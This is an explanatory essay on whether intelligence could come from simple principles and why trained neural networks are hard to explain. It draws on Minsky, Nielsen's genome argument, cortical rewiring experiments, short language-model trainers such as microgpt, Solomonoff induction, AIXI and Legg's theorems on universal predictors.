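# Can intelligence be a simple or linear process, and why are neural networks hard to explain step by step?

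## What "simple", "linear" and "step by step" mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by trial and correction on examples. Neural networks now translate text, recognise faces, write software and prove mathematical theorems. Their makers can print out every number in them, but mostly cannot write down, in words or in ordinary code, how a large network arrives at its answers.

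This raises two questions. The first, which is old and general, is whether intelligence could come from a simple procedure or needs a great deal of machinery. The second is why it is so hard to write out what existing neural networks do as a list of steps, and to prove that the steps are right. The two questions could be treated as one if simple things are easy to explain. Whether they are depends on what "simple" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this discussion. "Linear" has two. In mathematics it describes a kind of function, and in everyday speech it describes things that happen one after another.

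### A working definition of intelligence

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common. Most describe an individual who interacts with an environment, can succeed or fail there, and has to learn because the environment is not fully predictable. Based on these features, Legg and Hutter informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

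Their set-up consists of an agent (anything that acts) and an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Since the reward can come from winning a game or solving a puzzle, the same signal can represent many different goals.

An agent that can predict what follows from each action can pick the better one. Some intelligence tests for people measure prediction almost directly. In Raven's progressive matrices, the subject sees a short sequence of abstract shapes and chooses the shape that continues it. Legg and Hutter point out that the right answer is the one that fits the simplest pattern behind the sequence. So a reasonable working definition of intelligence is success at prediction and at reaching goals, across many environments.

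This definition leaves the mechanism open, as a discussion of simplicity needs to. Reasoning, planning and abstract thought count only for what they help an agent achieve. A child learns quickly but knows little, while an adult can do far more straight away, and people disagree about which of these abilities should be called intelligence. Legg and Hutter favour learning, and attribute the ability to handle a hard problem immediately to experience.

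### How a neural network works

A network does arithmetic, so its input must be numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture or a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

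Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −1. For the inputs 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. ReLU keeps positive sums unchanged, so the output is 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. ReLU replaces negative sums with 0, so the output is 0. Many real networks also add a learned constant to each sum.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

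Before training, the weights are random numbers and the outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights slightly, a very large number of times. Suppose the right output for the inputs 4 and 1 is 2. The neuron above gives 1, so its squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1. From calculus, the rate at which this error changes with each weight is twice the output minus the target, times that weight's input. The rate is −8 for the first weight and −2 for the second. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error, and the first weight has four times the effect because its input is four times as large. The training procedure then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, for instance by a hundredth of its rate. The weights become 0.58 and −0.98, the output becomes 1.34, and the error falls from 1 to about 0.44.

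In a large network, the backpropagation algorithm computes these rates for every weight, working from the last layer back to the first. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. No one decides what a particular weight should stand for, which is part of what people mean when they say networks are "grown".

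### The recipe, the trained network and the run

In arguments about simplicity, "neural network" can mean three things. The recipe is everything people specify to make a network: the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), the training objective, the learning rule and the choice of data. The trained network is the result, a fixed structure with all its weights filled in. A run is one pass of an input through the trained network, which produces many intermediate numbers that differ for every input.

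The recipe can be very short. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small language model. The file includes everything from splitting text into tokens to calculating the rates of change. Karpathy wrote of the rest of the field's code, "Everything else is just efficiency." The network has 4,192 weights and learns to invent plausible first names. After about a minute of training on a laptop, its average error falls from about 3.3, equivalent to guessing at random among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among roughly eleven.

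Inventing names is a long way from general intelligence, and larger networks are possible only because of the efficiency that Karpathy sets aside. A better comparison is Kimi K3, a language model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the trained network. Moonshot AI's specification sheet, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. One person could read the code for this structure in a few days. A bug report on the copy hosted by Unsloth, a company that adapts open models, cites a passage around line 1,114 of the main file, so the file has at least about that many lines. Even if it had ten thousand, there would be 280 million weights for every line. Reading one weight per second, without sleep, would take a person about 89,000 years.

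That file is only part of the recipe. It leaves out the training software and data preparation, both of which are large engineering projects at this scale. People wrote the training software, though, and can explain it. A modest change to a recipe can produce a noticeably different network. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3's October 2026 successor as K3 with far more post-training, the stage that follows the long first stage of predicting text. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the AI researcher Raschka, adds that Moonshot also replaced one mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers. The score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose from about 56% to 61%.

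A run also uses only a small fraction of the trained network. Kimi K3 divides most of its layers into 896 blocks of neurons, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token (two further blocks are always active). A single token therefore passes through about 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total, and another token may take a different route. Someone who traced one run completely would learn what the network did with one token in one context, but little about the rest.

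Much disagreement disappears once people say which object they mean. "It is only multiplication and addition" is roughly true of the operations in the recipe, while "nobody knows how it works" refers to the trained network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) illustrated the difference with a network that recognises objects in photographs. Its recipe took fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn in a course. Training gave it millions of weights, and the two researchers could inspect all of them but could not say how the network distinguished cats from dogs.

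The disagreement about children and adults applies here too. People who identify intelligence with the ability to learn will look for it mainly in the recipe, and may well find something short, while those who identify it with present competence will look at the trained network. But a trained language model can also learn a new task from examples in its input, with its weights unchanged, so some of the ability to learn is in the trained network too.

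### Four senses of the question

The most exact sense of "simple" is *short to describe*. The description length of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Any program that produces an object, even if it isn't the shortest, sets an upper limit on the object's description length.

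One such limit for Kimi K3 is the download size of its weights, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about 12.5 trillion bits. In principle, running the training again with the same random starting numbers and the same data would also produce these weights. The training program is short, but it needs the data, which is enormous. So whether an intelligent system has a short description depends on whether the training data counts as part of the description. Lillicrap and Kording think that most of the information in a working network comes from the world, and that much of it can't be compressed.

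A short program can still behave in ways that nobody can foresee from reading it. For example, one program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232 along the way. Anyone can carry out each step, but a person given the rule and the number 27 can't foresee the long climb without doing the calculation.

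The second sense is *linear as a function*, which means that the output for a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of their outputs. The neuron worked out above is not linear in this sense. It outputs 1 for the input (4, 1) and 0 for (2, 3), so if it were linear, it would output 1 for their sum, (6, 4). Its weighted sum for (6, 4) is 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

Small linear functions are easy to understand, but large ones can be hard. A bank might score loan applicants by taking a million facts about each, multiplying every fact by its own weight, and adding up the results. This formula is linear, but an official who read one term per second for eight hours a day would need about 35 days to get through it, and would hardly be able to say at the end why one applicant scored higher than another. Because the formula is linear, each fact contributes the same amount whatever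 the other facts are, so it makes sense to list the largest contributions. That list is a good explanation if a few terms dominate, but no short list is enough if all million matter a little.

The bank's formula is linear in the mathematical sense but not in the everyday sense, because its terms can be added in any order. A thousand clerks could each add up a thousand of them at the same time. A process is *sequential in time*, the third sense, to the extent that each step has to wait for the result of the one before. The halving-and-tripling rule, as written, is sequential throughout. Kimi K3 is partly sequential, since it produces text token by token and its 93 layers work in order for each token. But each layer uses roughly a billion weights per token, and many of the multiplications within it can happen at the same time. A language model therefore does work step by step, but saying so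 explains little, because a single step contains more arithmetic than a person could do in a lifetime.

The fourth sense, *easy for a person to follow*, is what most people want from an explanation. A process is easy to follow if someone can keep an account of it in mind, use the account to predict what the process will do, and say why. How easy a process is to follow depends on people as much as on the process. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which can unfold in 255,168 ways, though a player who follows three rules will never lose. Writers of instruction books for the board game Go have long looked for something comparable, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, so far at least, people have understood only what they could describe compactly. A compact description may be necessary for understanding, but the example of the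 number 27 shows that it is not enough.

A person can also follow a process that isn't linear. For example, a program can sort a list by going through it, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeating this until it gets through without a swap. Sorting is not linear, because sorting two lists and then adding them can give a different result from adding them first. The lists (3, 1) and (1, 2) sort to (1, 3) and (1, 2), which add up to (2, 5), but the original lists add up to (4, 3), which sorts to (3, 4). It is still possible to explain why the program always works. Each swap reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by exactly one, so the swaps must eventually stop, and a list with no neighbours out of order is sorted. This argument covers every finite list, including those nobody has tried. It was available because a programmer included the swap for a reason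 they could state. With a trained network, researchers have to work backwards from the weights to find out whether there is such a reason.

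## Whether a few principles could produce intelligence

Psychologists and AI researchers have disagreed for decades about how many separate principles intelligence rests on. They have mostly had the human brain in mind, since for a long time it was their only good example. The number of principles partly determines how much there is to find inside an intelligent system.

### One principle or many

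Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that intelligence depends on a great many ideas. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." On his account, a mind is a large collection of processes that work in different ways, and it is powerful because it can try other methods when one fails. People learn several ways of reaching the same goal and remember how each goes wrong, so no method has to be perfect.

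The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby came to a similar view from evolution in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* (1994). They start from the premise that only natural selection builds complex, organised structures in living things. It does so when a structure solves a problem that recurs over many generations and affects reproduction, such as detecting predators. These problems need different solutions, so a brain should contain many specialised mechanisms rather than one general mechanism that starts out empty. They point out that bats echolocate, spiders spin webs and some birds migrate by the stars, all with the same basic nerve tissue. These abilities depend on how the neurons are arranged, which can't be inferred from facts about single neurons.

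The doubtful step is the inference that different problems need different mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby wrote elsewhere that a woman who used the same preferences to choose a mate as to choose food would choose a very strange mate. But a general learning mechanism could acquire one set of preferences for food and another for mates, much as a single training procedure gives a language model knowledge of both chemistry and French. Cosmides and Tooby reply that specialised circuits are often far more efficient, and can solve problems that general methods can't.

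John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped for something closer to physics. According to Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy said in 1978 that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. In a fuller version of the remark, the Manhattan Project comes after the conceptual breakthroughs, so the engineering follows the theory. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has a similar layered structure nearly everywhere, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of it performs the same basic operation on different inputs. Later writers turned this into the idea that the brain has "one learning algorithm".

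Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, treated these positions as two ends of a scale they called the "intelligibility of intelligence". At one end, a few simple principles are enough to design an efficient program that is intelligent in general, and at the other, people would have to assemble such a program from many special cases. Many forecasts seemed to depend on where intelligence lies on this scale. If intelligence is highly intelligible, they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, and so with little warning. Brain research would lead to machines that work like brains before anyone could copy a particular brain in full. AIs that surpassed people would also be much better at designing stronger AIs, so growth past the human level could be sudden. People might also understand the design well enough to show that it was safe.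 If intelligence is much less intelligible, they expected gradual progress, black-box methods and systems too complicated for proofs.

Salamon and colleagues collected mixed evidence. Larger brains go with higher intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, though only loosely, since elephants have larger brains than people. This relation would be surprising if every gain needed a new special trick. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be extremely hard to reach from a simple nervous system. On the other hand, people find their way through a forest much more easily than they do long sums in their heads, and Salamon and colleagues took this as a sign that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. They also noted that a learning program of under 100 lines can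 predict any computable source of data with unlimited computing power, but this doesn't settle whether a practical one can be as short. Overall, they thought the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility.

### The size of the genome

The physicist Michael Nielsen addressed the question quantitatively in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Any plan for a brain that a child inherits genetically has to fit into the genome, which is not very large.

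Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possible letters and takes two bits to record, so the difference is 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumed half, or 125 million bits. At about one bit per letter of English text, that equals some 25 million words, or about 30 King James Bibles. Nielsen estimated that describing the brain's 100 trillion connections, with ten numbers for each, would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times the brain's assumed share of the genetic difference. The genome therefore can't list the connections and can only supply a general layout and some rules for growth and learning.

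The figure of 125 million bits is unreliable. It leaves out everything people share with chimpanzees, which are also intelligent, and Nielsen says he is only guessing that the interesting principles lie in the difference. The figure also omits the location of each change, which a program would need to turn a chimpanzee genome into a human one. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even the whole human genome comes to 6 billion bits, less than a ten-millionth of Nielsen's figure for the wiring.

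The sum leaves out two other sources of information, the egg cell and the child's surroundings. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, so the cell's machinery would add to the description. But yeast has much of the same machinery and doesn't think, so little of what it adds is likely to be specific to intelligence. The child's surroundings are a more serious omission. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, one eye delivers in ten minutes as many bits as the whole genome holds. Much of this is repetition, and blind children grow up intelligent without any of it, so the raw count overstates what a child needs. Still, Nielsen treats a stimulating environment as a condition for the genetic plan to work, but it could equally be the source of most of what an adult knows.

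So the genome limits how large the inherited part of the recipe can be, but Minsky could still be right within that limit. If the brain has 300 distinct regions, 125 million bits would allow about 80,000 words of instructions for each, the length of a novel. Nielsen suggests that groups of specialists could together understand such a text. Perhaps they could, but even the one-line halving-and-tripling rule can behave in ways that surprise people who have read it.

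### Rewired ferrets and deaf cats

Experiments on animals test more directly whether different parts of the cortex learn in the same way. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group reported experiments that rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Desgent and Ptito describe the surgery in *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*. The surgeon damages one of the eye's usual targets in the midbrain and cuts the tract that carries sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which has lost its usual input.

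In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to edges at similar angles, and together they form an orderly map of all angles. Nielsen recounts that a similar but less orderly map appeared in the ferrets' auditory cortex. The ferrets could also use this map. In a follow-up study, the group trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, then destroyed the normal visual relay. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights, and lost this ability only when the group also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

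That is strong evidence that the auditory cortex was detecting the light, but detecting a light is an easy task. Makin and Krakauer, in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), object that it doesn't require the map of angles. The auditory cortex may have kept detecting signals as it always does, only with a new kind of signal. This weakens the claim that the region took on a new function. It weakens the idea of a common principle less, because a region that can detect signals from either sense is already fairly general.

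*Functional and structural changes throughout the auditory system*, a review of research on early deafness, reports that deaf cats are better than hearing cats at locating a small light at the edge of their vision. This advantage depends on an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. When experimenters temporarily switched the area off, deaf cats did no better than hearing ones. The area was still used to locate things, but by sight instead of sound. We wouldn't expect exactly this result if the cortex were fully general, or if it were a fixed set of modules.

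Minsky's evidence from anatomy was that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of them involved in different mental activities. These regions are in much the same places in everyone, and damage to one can cause a very specific loss, such as the inability to recognise faces. Nielsen answers that one principle can produce different structures, just as gravity produces the paths of both comets and planets. Artificial networks are a partial example. The experts in a layer of Kimi K3 have the same design, and training makes them respond to different tokens. But if Moonshot AI trained the model again from different random numbers, there would be no reason to expect a given expert to develop the same speciality. Since the layout of the brain is similar from person to person, something inherited must fix at least where the inputs arrive, and possibly a good deal more.

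### Written knowledge and learned knowledge

AI researchers have tried building both kinds of system. In the 1970s and 1980s, many built expert systems. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Stanford University's MYCIN had about 600 rules for choosing antibiotics. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists rated its treatment plans at least as highly as those of Stanford's medical faculty. But MYCIN could do nothing else, and a system for another field needed a new set of rules.

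The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought such programs failed outside their field because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down as logical statements, such as "people stay dead once they die". He hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. The team entered tens of millions of statements over nearly four decades, but Cyc never became a general learner of that kind.

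McCarthy also favoured logic. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) asked whether human-level AI would come from computers a thousand times faster, more Cyc axioms of the same kind or bigger neural networks, and answered "No." He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. Cyc's record supports him on the axioms. It is weaker evidence about Minsky's theory, because Minsky wanted a variety of mechanisms, and Cyc expressed its great variety of facts in one kind of language.

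McCarthy's doubts about faster computers and bigger networks have held up less well. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by reward, found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find this complexity. This is close to Minsky's view of the trained mind, combined with a preference for using general principles to produce it.

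Language models soon provided another case. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its number of weights, training data and computation increase together. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and almost the same architecture. It could perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 did poorly. New ideas did appear between McCarthy's talk and these models, most importantly the transformer, the 2017 architecture they are based on. The transformer is a compact idea, though whether it is a fundamental one in McCarthy's sense is a matter of taste.

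A defender of Minsky can object that general methods alone did not produce the abilities of language models. A language model learns from trillions of words written by intelligent people, so its training data already contains the results of many specialised minds. This is a good objection for language models, but it doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules and by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest existing programs. However, board games have exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most situations in life.

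### Programs of under a thousand lines

Nielsen leaned towards believing that a simple algorithm for intelligence exists, mainly because optimism makes research more productive. That is a reason to look for such an algorithm, but it isn't evidence that there is one. Nielsen doubted the strongest form of the idea, and predicted in the appendix that nobody will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, or a really easily described neural network, that implements artificial intelligence. Nielsen used "artificial intelligence" to mean a system that matches or exceeds human thinking.

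Programs that train language models now fit easily within that length. Karpathy's *microgpt* has 200 lines, and a programmer who replied to Karpathy wrote a 117-line variant. *GPT in a QR Code* compresses a similar program, including its training loop, into the 2,953 bytes that one QR code can hold, and relies on a web browser to unpack and run it. These programs train toy models, but Willison (2023), in *nanoGPT*, describes a program by Karpathy of about 600 lines that trains medium-sized models.

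| Object | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Toy language-model trainer in a QR code | 24 thousand |
| Human–chimpanzee difference for the brain, as Nielsen assumed | 125 million |
| Whole human genome | 6 billion |
| Kimi K3's weights, as downloaded | 12.5 trillion |
| Wiring of a human brain, on Nielsen's estimate | 70 quadrillion |

Simply running any of these short programs produces nothing close to human thinking. Karpathy lists what they lack compared with commercial models, which learn from trillions of tokens of filtered text, while *microgpt* learns from 32,000 names. Commercial models train on thousands of specialised chips for months, then learn from sample conversations and, after that, from scores on their own answers. Karpathy maintains that none of this alters the core algorithm.

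Even so, the efficiency that *microgpt* leaves out matters a great deal. In its one minute of training, *microgpt* makes about 7,000 predictions with 4,192 weights. If training time grows in proportion to both numbers, the same laptop would need nearly 7 billion years to train 104 billion weights, the number Kimi K3 uses per token, on one trillion tokens. So a 200-line program might implement artificial intelligence in principle, but it would run too slowly for anyone to test this.

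A more practical program is longer. Karpathy's *nanochat*, which covers everything from training to a chat window, has about 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025). Four hours of training on rented chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation, and 12 hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2. Karpathy compared such models to very young children, but said that with $1,000 of training they become much more coherent and can solve simple mathematics and programming problems (Fortune, 2025). The improvement comes from more computation, with no new principle. By February 2026, changes such as less precise arithmetic and larger batches of text had cut the time to reach GPT-2's level to under three hours, according to the project's page, *nanochat*. Engineering at this level looks rather like the accumulation of special tricks that Minsky would have expected, although the core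 that the tricks support is simple.

Nielsen's forecast about program length has therefore held so far, though only narrowly if we measure the central idea rather than a working system. Whether the forecast about an easily described network has held depends on what the description must include. Diehl's *GPT-2 in One Function* uses 70 lines to write out the whole calculation that GPT-2 performs on a text, but those lines are useless without the model's weights, which take up several gigabytes.

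Some recent networks reason well with very few weights. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a two-layer network with 7 million weights that repeatedly improves its own answer. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a solver can infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and about 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several language models with thousands of times as many weights scored lower at the time. But the small network had trained on puzzles of this kind, including the worked examples for the test puzzles, and it could do nothing else. Much of a language model's size may therefore be needed for the breadth of its knowledge, and far less for any one kind of reasoning.

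Salamon and colleagues had expected that if simple principles could produce intelligence, the resulting systems would be transparent. Neural networks have a simple core recipe, yet progress took enormous amounts of hardware, and the results are the black boxes that Salamon and colleagues associated with a lack of simple principles. McCarthy had allowed for this in 2004, when he remarked that a learning system might reach human level "without the understanding". A short recipe could produce two very different kinds of trained network. Training may have produced a few general methods that researchers could one day write down compactly, or something like Minsky's society, with a great many unrelated methods that each happened to lower the error.

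## What mathematics proves about simple universal learners

Short programs such as *microgpt* show only what people have written so far. To investigate what anyone could ever write, mathematicians have studied prediction in its most general form. The best-known result concerns the method behind the learning program under 100 lines long that Salamon and colleagues mentioned. No real computer could complete the calculation this method requires, however long it ran.

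### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, published the method in 1964. Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode text, pictures or anything else a computer stores. Now imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and prints as it goes, and flip a fair coin to choose each bit of the program. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005), Marcus Hutter defines the universal probability M(x) of a string x as the chance that the output begins with x. A given program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so short programs contribute far more than long ones:

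M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. Each program counts only up to the bit at which the computer finishes printing x. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One has 20 bits and continues with a 0, while the other has 30 bits and continues with a 1. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so the method gives the 0 a probability of about 99.9%. If a 1 comes next, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the method predicts using only the longer one.

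It is easy to prove that these predictions are good. Suppose that a program of 1,000 bits produces the data. That program alone contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to M(x), so M(x) never falls below this value, however long x becomes. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities the method gave to the symbols that actually came up. Every time it gave the actual symbol a probability of one half or less, the product at least halved, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even in an endless sequence. A similar result holds for sources that involve chance. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, if a program can compute those probabilities.

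Sterkenburg doubts that this mathematically justifies Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, though people often present it that way. To succeed eventually, the method only needs to give every possible source some weight from the start, and many other ways of assigning weights would also work. In the argument above, the preference for short programs affects how many errors the method can make, but not whether it eventually succeeds.

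No program can compute M(x), because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print x. A program that has printed nothing for a year might still print something tomorrow, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Running all programs for longer gives estimates of M(x) that rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close they are. A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as they improve.

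The definition also leaves open which programming language the computer uses. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the bound on errors only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. But the constant can be enormous. Defenders answer that the predictions of versions based on different languages converge as the data grow, and that people can approximate the method by limiting its running time. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these answers are incompatible, because the approximations' predictions do not always converge.

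In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) extended the method from prediction to action by combining it with decision theory. The resulting agent became known as AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Its definition fits on one line. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) called AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", although the choice of programming language is arguably a bias.

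If a definition is enough, AIXI shows that general intelligence can be extremely simple. But Hutter conceded in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". His original report contains a version that a computer could run. It does better than any agent limited to time t and space l, but its running time is of the order of t × 2ˡ. Even if l is only 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times the time limit for those agents.

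### Legg's theorems

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, examined whether a program that computers can run could be as simple and as general. He set very generous conditions. A predictor reads the symbols so far and always outputs a guess for the next one. It *can learn to predict* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may make any number of errors before that point, and nobody needs to know when it has reached it. The predictor also has as much time and memory as it needs for each guess.

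For any single sequence that a program can produce, there is a trivial predictor, which runs that program and reads off the next symbol. The difficulty is to find one predictor for all of them. Legg proved that none exists by constructing, for any predictor, a sequence on which it is always wrong. The recipe for this sequence is to ask the predictor for its guess, write down the opposite, and repeat. Take a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie:

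| Sequence so far | Guess | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is the simple alternating sequence 10101…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A better predictor might find the last time the current symbol occurred and guess the symbol that followed it, or guess 0 if the current symbol is new. It learns the alternating sequence after two errors. But the same construction defeats it with a sequence that begins 110 and then repeats 1100 forever. For each improved predictor, the construction produces a new sequence that defeats it.

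Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used one in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a universal logic of induction. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help much. Each symbol in the sequence can be the one the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Legg's contribution was to measure how complex the troublesome sequence is. A program can generate it using only the predictor and a few fixed instructions for reversing each guess, so the sequence's description length exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a description length of up to n bits. It fails on its own troublesome sequence, so that sequence must have a description length of more than n bits. The predictor's own description length must therefore be at least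 about n bits.

This bound is almost exact, because Legg also described a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that works. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have printed enough symbols, then follows one whose output matches the data. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length. So this predictor is long because it stores information about which programs print forever. Legg observed more generally that some individual sequences require a long predictor, and that the extra length must hold information that nobody could learn by watching the sequence.

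Legg's last theorem says that any consistent system of axioms that can express statements of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n" can't prove any such statement beyond some value of n, even though infinitely many are true. If it could, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for a given large n, and then print the predictor. The program would need only the axioms, which have a fixed length, and the number n, which is short to write down (a million takes 20 bits). But the predictor it prints must have a description length of about n. For large n, a short program would then have printed a predictor that no short program can print, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

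Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the limit is reached when n is on the order of 1,000 bits. That is 125 bytes, less than a twentieth of the size of the program in the QR code. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He thought the same limits apply to computable agents, such as those that learn by reward, because an agent that seeks rewards has to predict them.

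### How far these limits reach

Legg's own results show that a predictor does not always have to be as complex as the world it predicts. For example, a sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros has a description length of about a million bits. A predictor that always guesses 0 still learns it, because it makes about half a million errors and then none.

A less artificial case is a block of a million coin flips that repeats forever. One short program can learn any sequence of this kind by finding the shortest repeating block that fits the data and predicting that it will keep repeating. The program gets the million bits from the data, so it doesn't need to contain them. Legg's theorem is about the length a program must have before it sees any data if it is to succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity. A program that has to succeed in only one particular world, even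 a complex one, may be much shorter.

The popular reading is partly right for a trained network. Once a predictor makes no more errors, someone could feed its guesses back into it and reproduce the rest of the sequence. So the program and its memory together must contain at least as many bits as the shortest description of the rest of the sequence, up to a constant. In the example, the million bits end up in memory. A network that no longer has access to its training data must keep whatever it needs from them in its weights, however short its recipe. But real networks make errors, so they don't need a complete description of their world.

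None of this shows that the trained network is impossible to understand. "Repeat this block of a million bits" is a clear explanation, even though the block is long. Arguments about the limits of explanation need other premises.

Legg also proved that a single short predictor can learn a very wide range of sequences. After reading n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It goes through them from shortest to longest and uses the first whose output matches the data to predict the next symbol. If some program produces the sequence and, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the n-th symbol, this predictor will eventually learn the sequence. Sequences that require long predictors must therefore be very slow to compute. Legg called them "practically impossible to compute", so they probably matter little for predicting weather or language.

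This predictor is far too slow to use. After 50 symbols, it has to carry out up to about 2¹⁰² steps to guess the next one, which would take around 160,000 years on a supercomputer that performs a billion billion steps per second. Data can have a short description and still be impossible to learn in practice, as ciphers show. A modern stream cipher turns a secret key of 256 bits into a long string that looks random. A short program that contains the key can produce the string quickly, so the predictor would eventually learn it. But nobody knows a practical method that, without the key, predicts the next bit much better than guessing, and much of the internet's security depends on this.

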